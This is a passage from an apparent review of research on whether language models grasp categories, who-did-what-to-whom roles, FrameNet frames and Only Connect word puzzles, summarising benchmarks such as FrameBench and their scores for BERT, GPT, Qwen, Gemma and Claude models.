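As in Leap-of-Thought, the model has to supply the link from dog to mammal. Qin and colleagues took 126 chains from WordNet, such as the one from dog through canine, mammal and vertebrate to animal, and asked about every level. Each question came with four others that replaced the category with something unrelated ("are there any fruits?"), and it counted as correct only if the model answered all five correctly. The strictest of their three scores also required correct answers at every level of the chain.

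Six of the seven models with image training did better than their text-only counterparts, although the task involved only text. But when the researchers asked about categories directly ("Is it true that a cat is a feline?"), the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The models' representations of individual words also matched WordNet's hierarchy to almost the same degree before and after image training. Qin and colleagues conclude that image training made the models better at applying what they knew about categories to a scene, without changing that knowledge.

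The scores need some caution because in about 40% of the questions, the correct answer is "no" for the real category and for all four replacements. If the only dog in a scene is black, for example, there are no white mammals in it, and no white fruits. A model that always answered "no" would get all of these questions right without knowing that a dog is a mammal. Part of the gap between the models could therefore come from how readily they answer "no".

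Two findings count against another possible explanation, that the image models had practised on similar questions. Some of them had trained on GQA, the collection from which Qin and colleagues took their scenes and questions, but most did little better than chance without the description of the scene, so they had not memorised the answers. The two models that gained most, Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, had not trained on GQA. However, they had trained on other material besides pictures, so it is uncertain whether the pictures made the difference. Qin and colleagues did find that the image-trained Qwen performed better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines. This link was weaker and not statistically significant for its text-only counterpart.

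In a follow-up, *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite direction, how far knowledge from text extends to images. They connected small Qwen3 language models to an image system that had never processed text. They trained only the connection, using questions about specific things, such as whether a picture shows a parrot, and never labelled any picture as showing a bird. The combined system still recognised birds in new pictures at above-chance rates, using knowledge that can only have come from the language model.

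This is good evidence against word matching, since the system has to say whether a picture of a parrot shows a bird, and the word "parrot" appears nowhere in the prompt. But the language model did not apply the rule "if it is a parrot, it is a bird" regardless of the input. The system again succeeded only when the category's members resembled each other. When Xu and colleagues scrambled the training labels so that "parrot" might go with pictures of bandages and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus, the system fell to chance on "bird". When they swapped labels only among birds, it still succeeded.

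### Birds that don't fly

Leap-of-Thought treats every property of a category as shared by all its members. This works for properties such as having a belly button, but many everyday generalisations have exceptions. A program that applied the same rule to "birds can fly" would conclude that penguins can fly, a mistake that COMPS penalises.

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 28 models on 20 problems involving such generalisations. Performance varied widely with the model and the prompt's wording. Most models either treated statements like "birds fly" as true of every bird or failed to distinguish conclusions that must be true from those that are reasonable until one learns more. A model that never allows for exceptions still gets Leap-of-Thought items right, so a high score on that test would not reveal this weakness.

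## Tests that swap who did what to whom

"The waitress served the customer" and "the customer served the waitress" contain the same words but describe different events. Role tests use this exchange of agent and patient to create a distractor that category tests don't need. A program that registers only which words occur together can sometimes choose the right answer over a sister term such as "skirt", but it can't tell a sentence from its role-swapped version.

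A taxonomy like WordNet can't supply items for these tests, because it records general facts, such as that waitresses and customers are people. Who served whom depends on the sentence, and the reader has to get it from the grammar. FrameNet names the roles in an event, but a role test also needs nouns that suit one role much better than the other. The items come from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, where researchers write them by hand, so the sets are small.

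The two nouns being swapped should be the same kind of thing, such as a waitress and a customer, so that a model can't pass the test just by knowing that people act and objects don't. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, cite earlier work in which models preferred "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The laptop bought the teacher". The models could do this reliably only when one participant was living and the other was not, so they may have learned only that rule.

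### BERT and the waitress

Ettinger, who also tested BERT on categories and negation, took her role items from a 2016 experiment by Wing-Yee Chow and colleagues. One sentence begins "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had …", and its partner swaps the customer and the waitress. "Served" suits only the first sentence, but people's early brain response to the verb, the same measure as in the negation experiment, was similar in both. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* describes two common explanations. Either people don't use roles quickly enough to predict the verb, or the response reflects associations between words rather than a prediction about the sentence. People do notice the difference when they complete the sentences themselves with no time limit. They gave a verb that suited the original order more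 often in that order than in the reversed one, by 23 percentage points on average.

Ettinger used 88 of the sentences to score BERT on accuracy and sensitivity. Accuracy measures whether BERT predicts the verb that people gave most often. Sensitivity measures whether BERT gives that verb a higher probability in the right order than in the reversed order. Guessing would score 50% on sensitivity.

| Measure | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
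|---|---|---|
| People's verb ranked first | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| People's verb in the top five | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| Verb more probable in the right order | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| More probable by over one percentage point | 31.8% | 43.2% |

BERT's predictions usually moved in the right direction when the nouns changed places, but often only slightly. The change was large in the waitress example, where the larger model gave "served" a probability 0.6 higher in the right order, but "served" was still its top prediction in both orders. Ettinger concluded that BERT can distinguish the word orders and that its weakness is in predicting what typically happens between the participants.

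She also replaced one noun at a time with a vague word ("which one the waitress had …"). The larger model's top-five accuracy fell from 37.5% to about 20%, whichever noun she replaced. The smaller model's fell by less than 5 points, so it seems to have based many of its predictions on one noun alone.

The accuracy scores understate how well the models do. In about four-fifths of the sentences, no more than a third of people gave the most common verb. Ettinger's figures imply that one person chosen at random would match the most common answer roughly a third of the time at best. The sensitivity score doesn't have this problem, since it compares the same verb in two contexts.

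### A larger set that measures less

Shivagunde and colleagues enlarged the set of role items from 44 pairs to 750, and also enlarged the negation set. They used GPT-3 to generate the new sentences from a few examples and discarded about two-thirds of its output, mostly duplicates and sentences without a partner. They tested 22 models on how often the expected verb was among a model's top five predictions. RoBERTa-large, the best model on the original role items, fell from 55.7% to 26.1% on the larger set. A version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, scored highest on that set with 29.0%, while GPT-3 itself scored only 24.6%.

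The larger set is better for ranking models, because the estimated chance of detecting a real difference between the top two rose from 26% to 72%. But it is a poor test of roles. Two people who completed a sample of the sentences matched the expected verb only 10% of the time and agreed with each other hardly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). If people can't guess the verb, a model's failure to do so is weak evidence that it misunderstood the roles. Shivagunde and colleagues also couldn't calculate sensitivity to the reversal, the comparison that made the original items useful, because some pairs had the same verb in both orders.

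### Finding the subject without using it

Lee and colleagues reused the hand-written items to compare three ways of making a verb implausible. They measured the verb's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, in versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa.

| Change | Implausible version | People's early brain response | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the nouns | which waitress the customer served | Little effect | Weak effect |
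| Replace a noun | which readers the author had hired | Clear effect | Stronger effect |
| Change the verb's form | The hearty meal was devouring | Little effect | Strongest effect |

On the first two rows, the models resemble people's early response. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) also reports that GPT-2 underestimates how surprising reversed roles are. Models and people differ on the last row. For people, "the meal was devouring" is another role reversal, and their brains respond to it much as they do to the exchanged nouns. The models may treat "devoured" and "devouring" as separate words and have simply learned that "devoured" goes with meals.

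Lee and colleagues then examined whether the models had failed to distinguish the two nouns, using attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each word draws on the other words. In one head of the smallest GPT-2, 53% of the verb's attention went to its subject and under 20% to its object, in both orders. So the head's attention distinguished the waitress from the other noun, even though the model's prediction of "served" hardly depended on whether she was the one serving. This pattern is only a correlation and doesn't prove that the model uses that head to assign roles.

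### Sentence similarity: Denning and colleagues

If a model represents who did what to whom, two sentences about the same event should have similar representations even when their grammar differs. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested this with BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which range from 110 million to 8 billion parameters. They used versions trained only to predict words, to find out what that training teaches by itself.

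A model represents a sentence as a long list of numbers, the activity of its hidden units. Denning and colleagues took these numbers at the full stop (or, in BERT, at a special marker that stands for the whole sentence) and compared two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The result is 1 if the lists are the same apart from their overall scale and about 0 if they are unrelated. The first experiment had 94 base sentences, each with four variants. For "The lawyer saved the author", the variants were these:

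| Variant | Same roles? | Same grammar? | Similarity rank in models | Similarity for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | No | Yes | 1 | Low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Yes | No | 2 | High |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Yes | Yes | 3 | High |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | No | No | 4 | Low |

All four models represented the reversed sentence, "The author saved the lawyer", as closer to the base sentence than the passive version, which describes the same event as the base. The 117 people who rated the pairs judged the passive version to be closer. They rated the reversed sentence about as low as the one that differed in everything, although nobody had told them to pay attention to roles.

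The models' ranking partly reflects shared words, which is probably why the paraphrase with "attorney" and "writer" came only third. Shared nouns can't explain the order of the top two, since both contain "lawyer" and "author". But the passive adds "was" and "by", so some extra distance is reasonable in a measure that covers the whole sentence.

In the second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for role information that the overall similarity might hide. They wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". With so many structures, no simple rule about word order or the word "by" can identify who gave what to whom. People again rated sentences as more similar when the same person did the giving. The models' overall similarities mostly showed no such effect, or the reverse.

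The researchers then trained a simple classifier to judge from the hidden units whether two sentences had the same roles. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on pairs from the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible splits. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, did slightly better on average, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the structures.

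The same type of classifier did much better with attention weights, reaching 79% with those of one head in BERT and doing about equally well however much the grammar of the two sentences differed. In that head, the verb and the thing given both attended more to the giver than to the recipient in most structures. About 70% of people rated same-role pairs as more similar, but the comparison is rough because they were judging similarity, not roles. Denning and colleagues could test only BERT's heads in this way, since in the other models a word can't attend to later words.

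### Why a weak signal can still give the right answer

Despite these results, the models could still answer "Who saved whom?" correctly. A representation also has to encode the topic, the words, the grammar and whatever helps predict the next word, so roles may have little effect on the overall similarity and still be easy to extract. Suppose a representation has 100 numbers, each 1 or −1, and only one of them encodes the roles. Reversing the roles flips the sign of that number, which gives a similarity of (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98. Any later part of the model that uses that number can still distinguish the two sentences every time.

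The classifier was meant to find such a number, but its design makes some codes hard to detect. It received the difference between the two representations. If the number is 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is, the difference is 0 for pairs with the same roles and 2 or −2 for pairs with opposite roles. The classifier was linear, so it could only set a single cut-off on this difference, and no cut-off separates 0 from both 2 and −2. At best, it would get three-quarters of the pairs right. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers could miss role information in a more complex form, but the classifiers would also have trouble detecting this simple form.

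When a model answers a question, it can also use attention heads like the one that tracked the giver to draw on its representation of every earlier word, not just its state at the full stop.

Denning and colleagues chose not to ask the models questions because a model might fail by not knowing what "agent" means, or succeed through a shallow trick. The second worry is reasonable, but a question such as "Who saved the author?" avoids the first because it uses no technical terms. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used questions of this kind with very small models that they had trained on Wikipedia. They froze the main part of each model and trained only its word representations and a simple layer that marks the answer in the sentence. Their largest model scored 44.7 on a measure of overlap with the right answer, compared with 26.1 when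 the frozen part was random and 65.8 when they trained everything. Learning to predict words had therefore taught the model something useful for finding participants, but training the whole model on the task worked much better. The sentences were not role reversals, so plausibility could have helped with many of the questions.

### Asking newer models

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, asked seven models about sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". The correct answer to "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" is then "no", but a model that relies on plausibility will answer "yes". OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini scored close to 100%, even when they also had to solve sums placed between the words.

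On most of the sentence types, GPT-4o's accuracy on implausible sentences fell when it also had to solve arithmetic problems. It often misread passives and sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", which become plausible if one ignores the small grammatical words. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse on implausible sentences even when they could ignore the arithmetic. People's accuracy on implausible sentences also fell, from 92% to 75%, when they had to do the arithmetic, but only 14 participants remained after screening.

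The high scores are partly due to selection. Emura and Sugawara admitted only models that got at least 70% of the implausible sentences right without sums, and they dropped any sentence type on which a model scored below 80%. This removed two types for every model, both with two objects in a row after the verb. The same two types were removed for people, so the difficulty is not unique to models.

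More complicated grammar brings the reliance on plausibility back. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, nested up to six clauses inside one another, as in "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". They asked what each participant did and who acted on it. In the implausible versions, each participant does what another would normally do, so that a mailman might seat a waiter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got these percentages right:

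| Nested clauses | Reasoning mode | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 99.2 | 95.4 |
| 1 | On | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 6 | Off | 80.9 | 43.0 |
| 6 | On | 94.6 | 91.9 |

With one nested clause, Claude did almost as well on implausible sentences as on plausible ones. With six, it scored nearly 38 points lower on the implausible sentences, and reasoning mode recovered almost all of that loss. The comparison is less strict than a role swap because the plausible and implausible sentences contain different words, some of them rarer. Six nested clauses are also far more than ordinary English uses. In a pilot with 24 volunteers, people's accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% with one nested clause to 39% with three, but was 72% with four, which suggests that the sample was too small to give a reliable trend.

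Some errors in reasoning mode came from models not accepting an absurd event as stated. In one nested sentence, a teacher reads a mailman his rights, but Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that nobody in the sentence directly read him his rights.

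## FrameBench: telling apart situations described by the same verb

"He left the bank after talking with a friend" describes a man walking out of a building. "He left the bank at the age of sixty" describes a man quitting his job, although the sentence never mentions a job. A reader infers one because "left" can mean "quit" and because many people stop working at around sixty. In FrameNet's terms, the verb evokes a different frame in each sentence, and the second frame includes an employee and an employer. Both sentences have "he" as the subject and "the bank" as the object, so these grammatical roles don't distinguish the frames.

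*FrameBench*, by Chihiro Yano and Ryohei Sasano, opens with these sentences and tests whether language models infer such background. One item gives the model two sentences with "left" and asks it to select all those in which a man called Noah quits his job. The question uses everyday words, so a model doesn't need to know what a frame is. To answer the same question about the two bank sentences, a model would have to work out that the second man had a job there.

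### How two frames become a question

Yano and Sasano looked for verbs that can evoke more than one frame and paired up the frames. They drew 800 pairs at random from English FrameNet. Japanese FrameNet is smaller and had only 335 suitable pairs, so they used all of them and made two items from each. For every pair, GPT-5 received the names, definitions, core roles and example sentences of both frames. It then wrote three things:

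- a question that describes one of the frames in ordinary language
- a base pair, which has one sentence for each frame, worded as similarly as possible
- an extended pair, which has another sentence for each frame, with no limit on how much the wording differs

The model sees one pair at a time and answers "Sentence A", "Sentence B", "both" or "neither". Exactly one sentence is right in every scored pair, so guessing would score 25%. "Both" and "neither" are included so that an unsure model doesn't have to choose between the sentences. Each pair appears in both orders and with five versions of the prompt.

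Three native speakers of each language answered the questions and judged whether the sentences sounded natural. An item stayed in the test only if at least two speakers chose the intended answer for both pairs and at least two found the language acceptable. This left 599 of 731 English items and 500 of 549 Japanese ones. Most of the rejected English items failed only because they sounded unnatural, but 43 (about 6% of all English items) failed because speakers disagreed with the answer key. The Japanese drafts were clumsier, so one of the researchers had revised them by hand before this check.

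The distinctions being tested come from FrameNet's frames, but GPT-5 wrote the sentences and may have written ones that are easy for language models. To check this, Yano and Sasano had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 100 more English items. GPT-5 scored 97.9% on these, compared with 99.1% on the main set, while Gemini rose from 99.3% to 100%. Models thus do slightly better on items from their own family, but the ranking of all the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.986).

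This doesn't rule out that both models write easy sentences. Nobody checked the Gemini items by hand. If 6% of them also had disputable answers, Gemini's perfect score would include a few items where its answers matched its own answer key but people would disagree.

### Scores and the effect of reasoning mode

The human annotators averaged 96.3% in English and 94.9% in Japanese. The table shows the percentages for some of the models. GPT-5 and Gemini ran only in reasoning mode.

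| Model | English, reasoning off | English, reasoning on | Japanese, reasoning off | Japanese, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 99.3 | – | 97.5 |
| GPT-5 | – | 99.1 | – | 96.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | – | 93.5 | – | 83.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.5 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.1 | 98.6 | 83.7 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.1 | 95.5 | 56.7 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48.5 | 80.3 | 30.0 | 60.7 |
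| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 47.6 | 33.3 | 25.4 | 24.2 |

The human scores come from the same answers that decided which items to keep, so a majority vote of the three annotators would score 100% by construction. Before the filtering, their individual answers matched the English key about 93.5% of the time, so the selection added roughly three points. New readers would probably score a little below 96.3%. Some human errors in a long series of similar questions are surely lapses of attention, though, so the scores do not show that the best models understand these verbs better than people do.

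Reasoning mode makes a large difference for small models. Qwen3.5-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, gains 32 points on FrameBench in English but only 11 on MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge. One explanation is that writing out steps can help a model apply what it has learned about a verb to a particular sentence, but can't supply a fact it never learned.

Part of the gain from reasoning comes from making the models less sensitive to sentence order and prompt wording. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B got 90.8% right when the correct sentence came first and 71.4% when it came second. With reasoning, it got 96.2% and 94.8%. Prompt wording mattered even more for Gemma 4 E4B, another small model. Its scores on the five prompts had a standard deviation of 20 points without reasoning and 1 point with it. A low score from a small model without reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it can't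 tell the situations apart.

It is less clear how much the high scores depend on the verb. A model could ignore "left" and choose the second bank sentence because "the age of sixty" suggests retirement. The base pairs don't prevent this, since the phrase that separates the two frames has to stay in the sentence. They were harder than the extended pairs for every model in English, but usually by less than 5 points. Yano and Sasano report no baseline with the verb removed. Changing "left" to "joined" would also help detect such a model, because a man who joins a bank at sixty isn't quitting his job.

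### The Japanese version

The strongest models did almost as well in Japanese as in English, but the weaker ones did worse in Japanese. GPT-5 nano's score dropped by nearly 10 points, compared with 1.4 for the human annotators. GPT-5 wrote the first drafts of the Japanese items, but Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, both much easier to run, scored higher than GPT-5 on them.

Extra training on Japanese did not improve FrameBench scores. The Qwen3 Swallow models start from the same base as the ordinary Qwen3 models but are trained on more Japanese text. They scored 5 to 7 points higher than the ordinary models on a separate test of Japanese culture and customs, but about a point lower on FrameBench (84.0% against 85.0% for the 8-billion-parameter versions).

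The Japanese results also make memorisation less likely. *The Multilingual FrameNet Corpus* (Fiumanò, Lazzari et al., 2026) combines FrameNet annotations from ten languages but omits Japanese because the Japanese FrameNet is not publicly available. Models have therefore probably seen little or none of it in training, though they have probably seen much of the English FrameNet. They may still have benefited from the English version, since FrameNets in other languages often reuse its frames.

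Training on images had a mixed effect. Without reasoning, versions of Qwen3 that can process images beat their text-only counterparts at all four sizes in English, but with reasoning they did so at only two. The image versions also score higher on general knowledge, so image training may not explain their advantage. Qin and colleagues found stronger support for image training with questions about categories.

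### Naming the frame instead

Yano and Sasano also asked the models to identify frames directly. In this second test, the model receives three worked examples, then one sentence from FrameNet and the names and definitions of two frames that the sentence's verb can evoke. It chooses one of the frames or answers that neither fits. The test has 400 questions in English, based on 200 of the verb and frame pairs behind FrameBench.

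| Model (reasoning on) | FrameBench, English | Naming, English | Naming, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 84.0 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 82.5 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.6 | 82.0 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.6 | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.5 | 81.0 | 71.0 |

In English, the leading models score about 15 to 18 points lower at naming frames than on FrameBench. More surprisingly, the differences between models nearly disappear. Qwen3.5-4B makes about six times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro on FrameBench, but the two are almost level at naming frames. In Japanese, the 8-billion-parameter Swallow model scores 78.8%, slightly more than GPT-5. If naming frames were simply a harder test of understanding, the stronger models should still score clearly higher. The similar scores suggest that the answer key is partly responsible for the drop.

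The naming questions also use FrameNet sentences, which nobody selected to make the frame obvious, and no panel of native speakers removed the disputed ones. FrameBench shows two sentences side by side, which makes the contrast easier to notice. Asking models to name the frames in FrameBench's sentences would be a fairer comparison.

Other studies do support the idea that the answer key is partly to blame. Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, point out that frames overlap, so one expression can reasonably evoke more than one frame. For example, in a sentence about children who "started going to school this year", the school may be a destination or an activity the children have begun. Belcavello and colleagues treat both interpretations as legitimate, whereas a test with one right answer has to count one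 of them as an error.

*Do LLMs Encode Frame Semantics?* (Chundru, Poddar and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of two quite different systems on FrameNet's standard test sentences. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the task made 538 errors, and an older system that matches words to definitions made 519. They both got the same 320 words wrong, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on only about 40. In 296 of the 320 cases they also chose the same wrong frame, although this is automatic when a word has only two candidate frames.

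Some of the shared errors are debatable. In a sentence about experiments to extract uranium from phosphate rock, the candidates for "extract" were Removing and Mining. Both systems chose the one FrameNet counts as wrong, but either is defensible.

### Knowing the distinction and knowing the label

Chundru and colleagues also varied how they asked the question. Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.9% when it was given only the names of the candidate frames and had to write out its choice. On the same sentences and candidates, it scored 80.1% when they put a letter in front of each name and asked for the letter. Adding five worked examples raised the lower score to 79.1%.

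They then tested whether models can explain the frames. GPT-4o received only a frame's name and wrote a definition for it. Llama used these definitions, with the names hidden, to identify frames in sentences. It got 80.0% right, compared with 78.4% when it used FrameNet's own definitions. GPT-4o can evidently describe what most frames cover well enough for this task. Some of this ability may come from FrameNet text in its training data, and a name like "Mining" already indicates what the frame covers.

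Results for role labelling are similar. In *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?*, Devasier, Mediratta and Li (2025) gave models a sentence and its frame and asked them to mark which words fill which role. GPT-4o, with examples in the prompt, reached an F1 of 0.59. After training on FrameNet's annotations, a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters reached 0.70, and the 72-billion-parameter version reached 0.79. The smallest Qwen probably beat GPT-4o because training taught it FrameNet's conventions, such as exactly where a phrase begins and ends, rather than because it understands events better.

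An example from Garat and colleagues shows how such conventions affect the score. In a sentence about a professional assassin who climbed the walls and murdered a woman, FrameNet marks "who" as the Killer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 marked "a professional assassin" instead and lost the point, although it correctly identified the murderer. On the Killing frame, adding worked examples raised F1 by 30 to 41 points in all four models tested. Garat and colleagues conclude that frame definitions and what the models learned in training are not enough for this task.

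Conventions don't explain everything, however. Devasier and colleagues also tested a trained model, Phi-4, on roles that never occurred in its training data. Its F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.52 on these roles, but only to 0.71 on new frames. The unfamiliar roles tend to be specific to one frame. The model may have failed to understand them, or it may have had no way to learn how FrameNet's annotators apply them. We can't tell which from the scores.

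*FrameNet Semantic Role Classification by Analogy* (Ngo, Afantenos and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network without any role labels. The network uses BERT's representations of words and learns only whether two phrases play the same role in the same frame. If leaves provide trees with fertiliser and lentils furnish humans with protein, the leaves and the lentils match because both are the supplier. To label a new phrase, the system compares it with seven annotated examples of each role in the frame and picks the role with the most matches. It chose the correct role 79.3% of the time.

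A similar network that Ngo and colleagues trained to name the role directly scored only 20.6%. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of matching, because the matching system is limited to the roles of one frame, while FrameNet has around 1,200 roles. But the result shows that a system can sort participants by role without learning what the roles are called.

Still, labels and understanding are connected. Devasier and colleagues used roles to choose between frames. They had Phi-4 try to fill in the roles of each candidate frame, then picked a frame for which it had filled at least one role. At first this method got only 26.2% of ambiguous words right, because the model had been trained only on frames that fitted and found participants for almost any frame. After training that included unsuitable frames, it reached 86.2%, slightly better than any earlier system. To name the frame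 correctly, the model had to identify which participants the sentence allows.

### Participants that nobody mentions

FrameBench shows whether a model has recognised the type of situation, but rarely whether it has identified the participants. A model can decide that the second man quit his job without working out that the bank was his employer. Asking about the participants would test this more directly. *FrameEOL* (Yano, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two sentences about a man losing a gold medal, by .02 points in the first and at a restaurant in the second. When asked whether there was an opponent, ChatGPT answered yes for the first and no for the second, explaining that the man in the restaurant had misplaced his medal. This is one example, but the same method would work for a whole test.

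Ordinary role labelling often misses participants that a reader has to infer. Belcavello and colleagues used a program called LOME to annotate Brazilian television news. FrameNet's annotators record essential roles even when the sentence doesn't mention them, but LOME can only label words that are in the sentence. It supplied 34% of the required roles, while people working without it supplied 96%. Annotators who reviewed its output accepted only 6.6% of the annotations unchanged. LOME's score therefore reflects what its output format can express as well as what it has learned about events.

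### The errors that remain

When strong models fail on FrameBench, they usually answer "both". With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B chose both sentences in 1.1% of cases and the wrong one alone in only 0.2%. Yano and Sasano examined several items using one version of the prompt and eight Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. These are two of the hardest:

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| In which does the speaker get hurt? | I grazed my knee on the wall. | I grazed the wall with my knee. |
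| In which does someone carry out a ceremonial rite? | They christened their new boat with a bottle of champagne. | They christened their new boat the Sea Breeze. |

Only Gemma 4 E4B got the first item right. This item comes close to testing roles, because the knee is the injured part in one sentence and only the part that touches the wall in the other. But in the full version the speaker is also rounding a corner too fast, and someone who scrapes a wall with a knee at that speed may well get hurt.

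The only model to answer the second question correctly was Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose overall score of 33% suggests that it was lucky. People who christen a boat at a pier are quite possibly holding a ceremony, whether or not the sentence mentions champagne. The key isn't arbitrary, since at least two of the three annotators agreed with it on both items. But the key is based on what the verb itself conveys, and "both" is a reasonable answer to each item if the question is what probably happened.

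A third item separates the models more clearly. The model must choose the sentence in which somebody is trying to follow the speaker, and the options are "I lost the guards in the crowd" and "I lost my wallet in the crowd". The first is correct, but it doesn't mention a pursuit, so the model has to infer that the guards were following. The two smallest Qwen models and the smallest Gemma got it wrong, and all the larger ones got it right.

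## Only Connect walls: finding hidden groups among misleading words

A FrameBench question specifies which situation the model should look for. In the "wall" puzzle on the British television quiz *Only Connect*, contestants have to sort sixteen words into four groups of four without being told what the words in each group have in common. The puzzle writers also deliberately include words that seem to belong in more than one group.

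### One wall, step by step

Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, collected 618 walls from the show's first 15 seasons. One of them has these words, listed here in a scrambled order:

*Magic, Bramley, pool, Dakota, Jazz, Thunder, gala, Amy, Fuji, goggles, Lady Bird, Heat, costume, Cameo, Dwayne, Celtics*

Many people will notice the apples first. There are five of them (Bramley, Cameo, Fuji, gala and Jazz), so one must belong elsewhere, but nothing about the apples indicates which. There are also five American basketball teams and five people with the surname Johnson. Only one connection has exactly four candidates, the words that can follow "swimming". Once "gala" goes there, the other groups fall into place one after another:

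| Connection | Words in the group | Word that also fits but belongs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming … | costume, gala, goggles, pool | – |
| Apples | Bramley, Cameo, Fuji, Jazz | gala |
| Basketball teams | Celtics, Heat, Magic, Thunder | Jazz |
| … Johnson | Amy, Dakota, Dwayne, Lady Bird | Magic |

A misleading word in an Only Connect wall can fit a group it doesn't belong to, unlike a sister term in WordNetQA, which is a wrong answer. A Gala is an apple, and putting it with the apples is a mistake only because that leaves the swimming group one word short. A solver therefore has to find the relations and keep track of several groups at once, and we can't tell from a wrong solution which of these abilities was lacking.

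Sometimes the false group's theme is not one of the themes in the solution. *Connecting the Dots* (Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Connections, a similar puzzle that the *New York Times* has published daily since June 2023. "Likes", "followers", "shares" and "insults" look like a group about social media. In the solution, "followers" belongs with words for conformists and "shares" with forms of company ownership, while "likes" and "insults" are both possible meanings of "digs".

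### GPT-4 and the contestants

Alavi Naeini and colleagues set aside 494 of the walls for testing and gave models two tasks. In the grouping task, the model sorts a wall's sixteen words into four groups. In the naming task, it receives the four correct groups and states what connects the words in each. For comparison, the researchers watched every episode and recorded the contestants' results.

The results for grouping were very lopsided, even though GPT-4 was among the strongest models of the time:

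| Player | Walls solved (of 494) | Groups found (of 1,976) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no worked examples | 6 | 239 |
| GPT-4, 1 example | 4 | 262 |
| GPT-4, 3 examples | 5 | 272 |
| GPT-4, 5 examples | 7 | 269 |
| GPT-4, 10 examples | 3 | 249 |
| Contestants | 285 | 1,405 |

GPT-4 did much better than chance. There are about 2.6 million ways to split a wall's sixteen words into four groups of four, and random splits would produce only about four correct groups in the whole test set. GPT-4 found more than 200, but it hardly ever found all four groups on the same wall.

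Worked examples helped models with COMPS, where every item requires the same kind of inference, but the connections on the walls vary so much that ten solved walls are little help with the next. Alavi Naeini and colleagues suggest that the examples mainly showed GPT-4 the expected format, and one example is enough for that.

The comparison with people put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. Contestants play in teams of three and learn immediately whether a group is right, whereas GPT-4 had a single attempt. It also had to write down its four groups straight away, in at most 144 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it had no room to list the apples, notice that there were five and look for another group for one of them. Many walls also depend on British general knowledge, such as the names of professional snooker players.

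GPT-4 did much better under easier conditions. In *Missed Connections*, Todd, Merino and colleagues (2024) had it play the *New York Times* puzzle one group at a time, with several wrong guesses allowed. According to NYU Tandon's summary of the study, *Can you solve Connections better than a computer?*, it solved about 29% of the puzzles, or 39% when the prompt guided it through the reasoning step by step. The comparison is rough because the puzzles differ, but it suggests that the score of about 1% on the walls partly reflects how researchers ran that test.

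In the naming task, contestants gave an acceptable answer for about 80% of the groups. GPT-4's best scores were between 41% and 45%, but these measure how closely its wording or meaning matched the official answer, not how often it was right. On one measure, "bridges in London" scores only 0.40 when the official answer is "Thames bridges", although a lenient quizmaster might accept it. GPT-4's scores therefore probably understate how many connections it named correctly.

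Samadarshi and colleagues had a person judge the answers instead. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a group in the *New York Times* puzzles, it also gave the right connection about 87% of the time on average. When it gave the wrong connection, it may sometimes have found the group by elimination, since the last four words form a group even if the solver doesn't know what connects them.

### Taking the misleading words away

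Psychologists call it "fixation" when seeing a wrong answer makes it harder for people to think of the right one. Alavi Naeini and colleagues suspected that something similar was happening in language models, so they made two altered versions of the 494 walls to test this.

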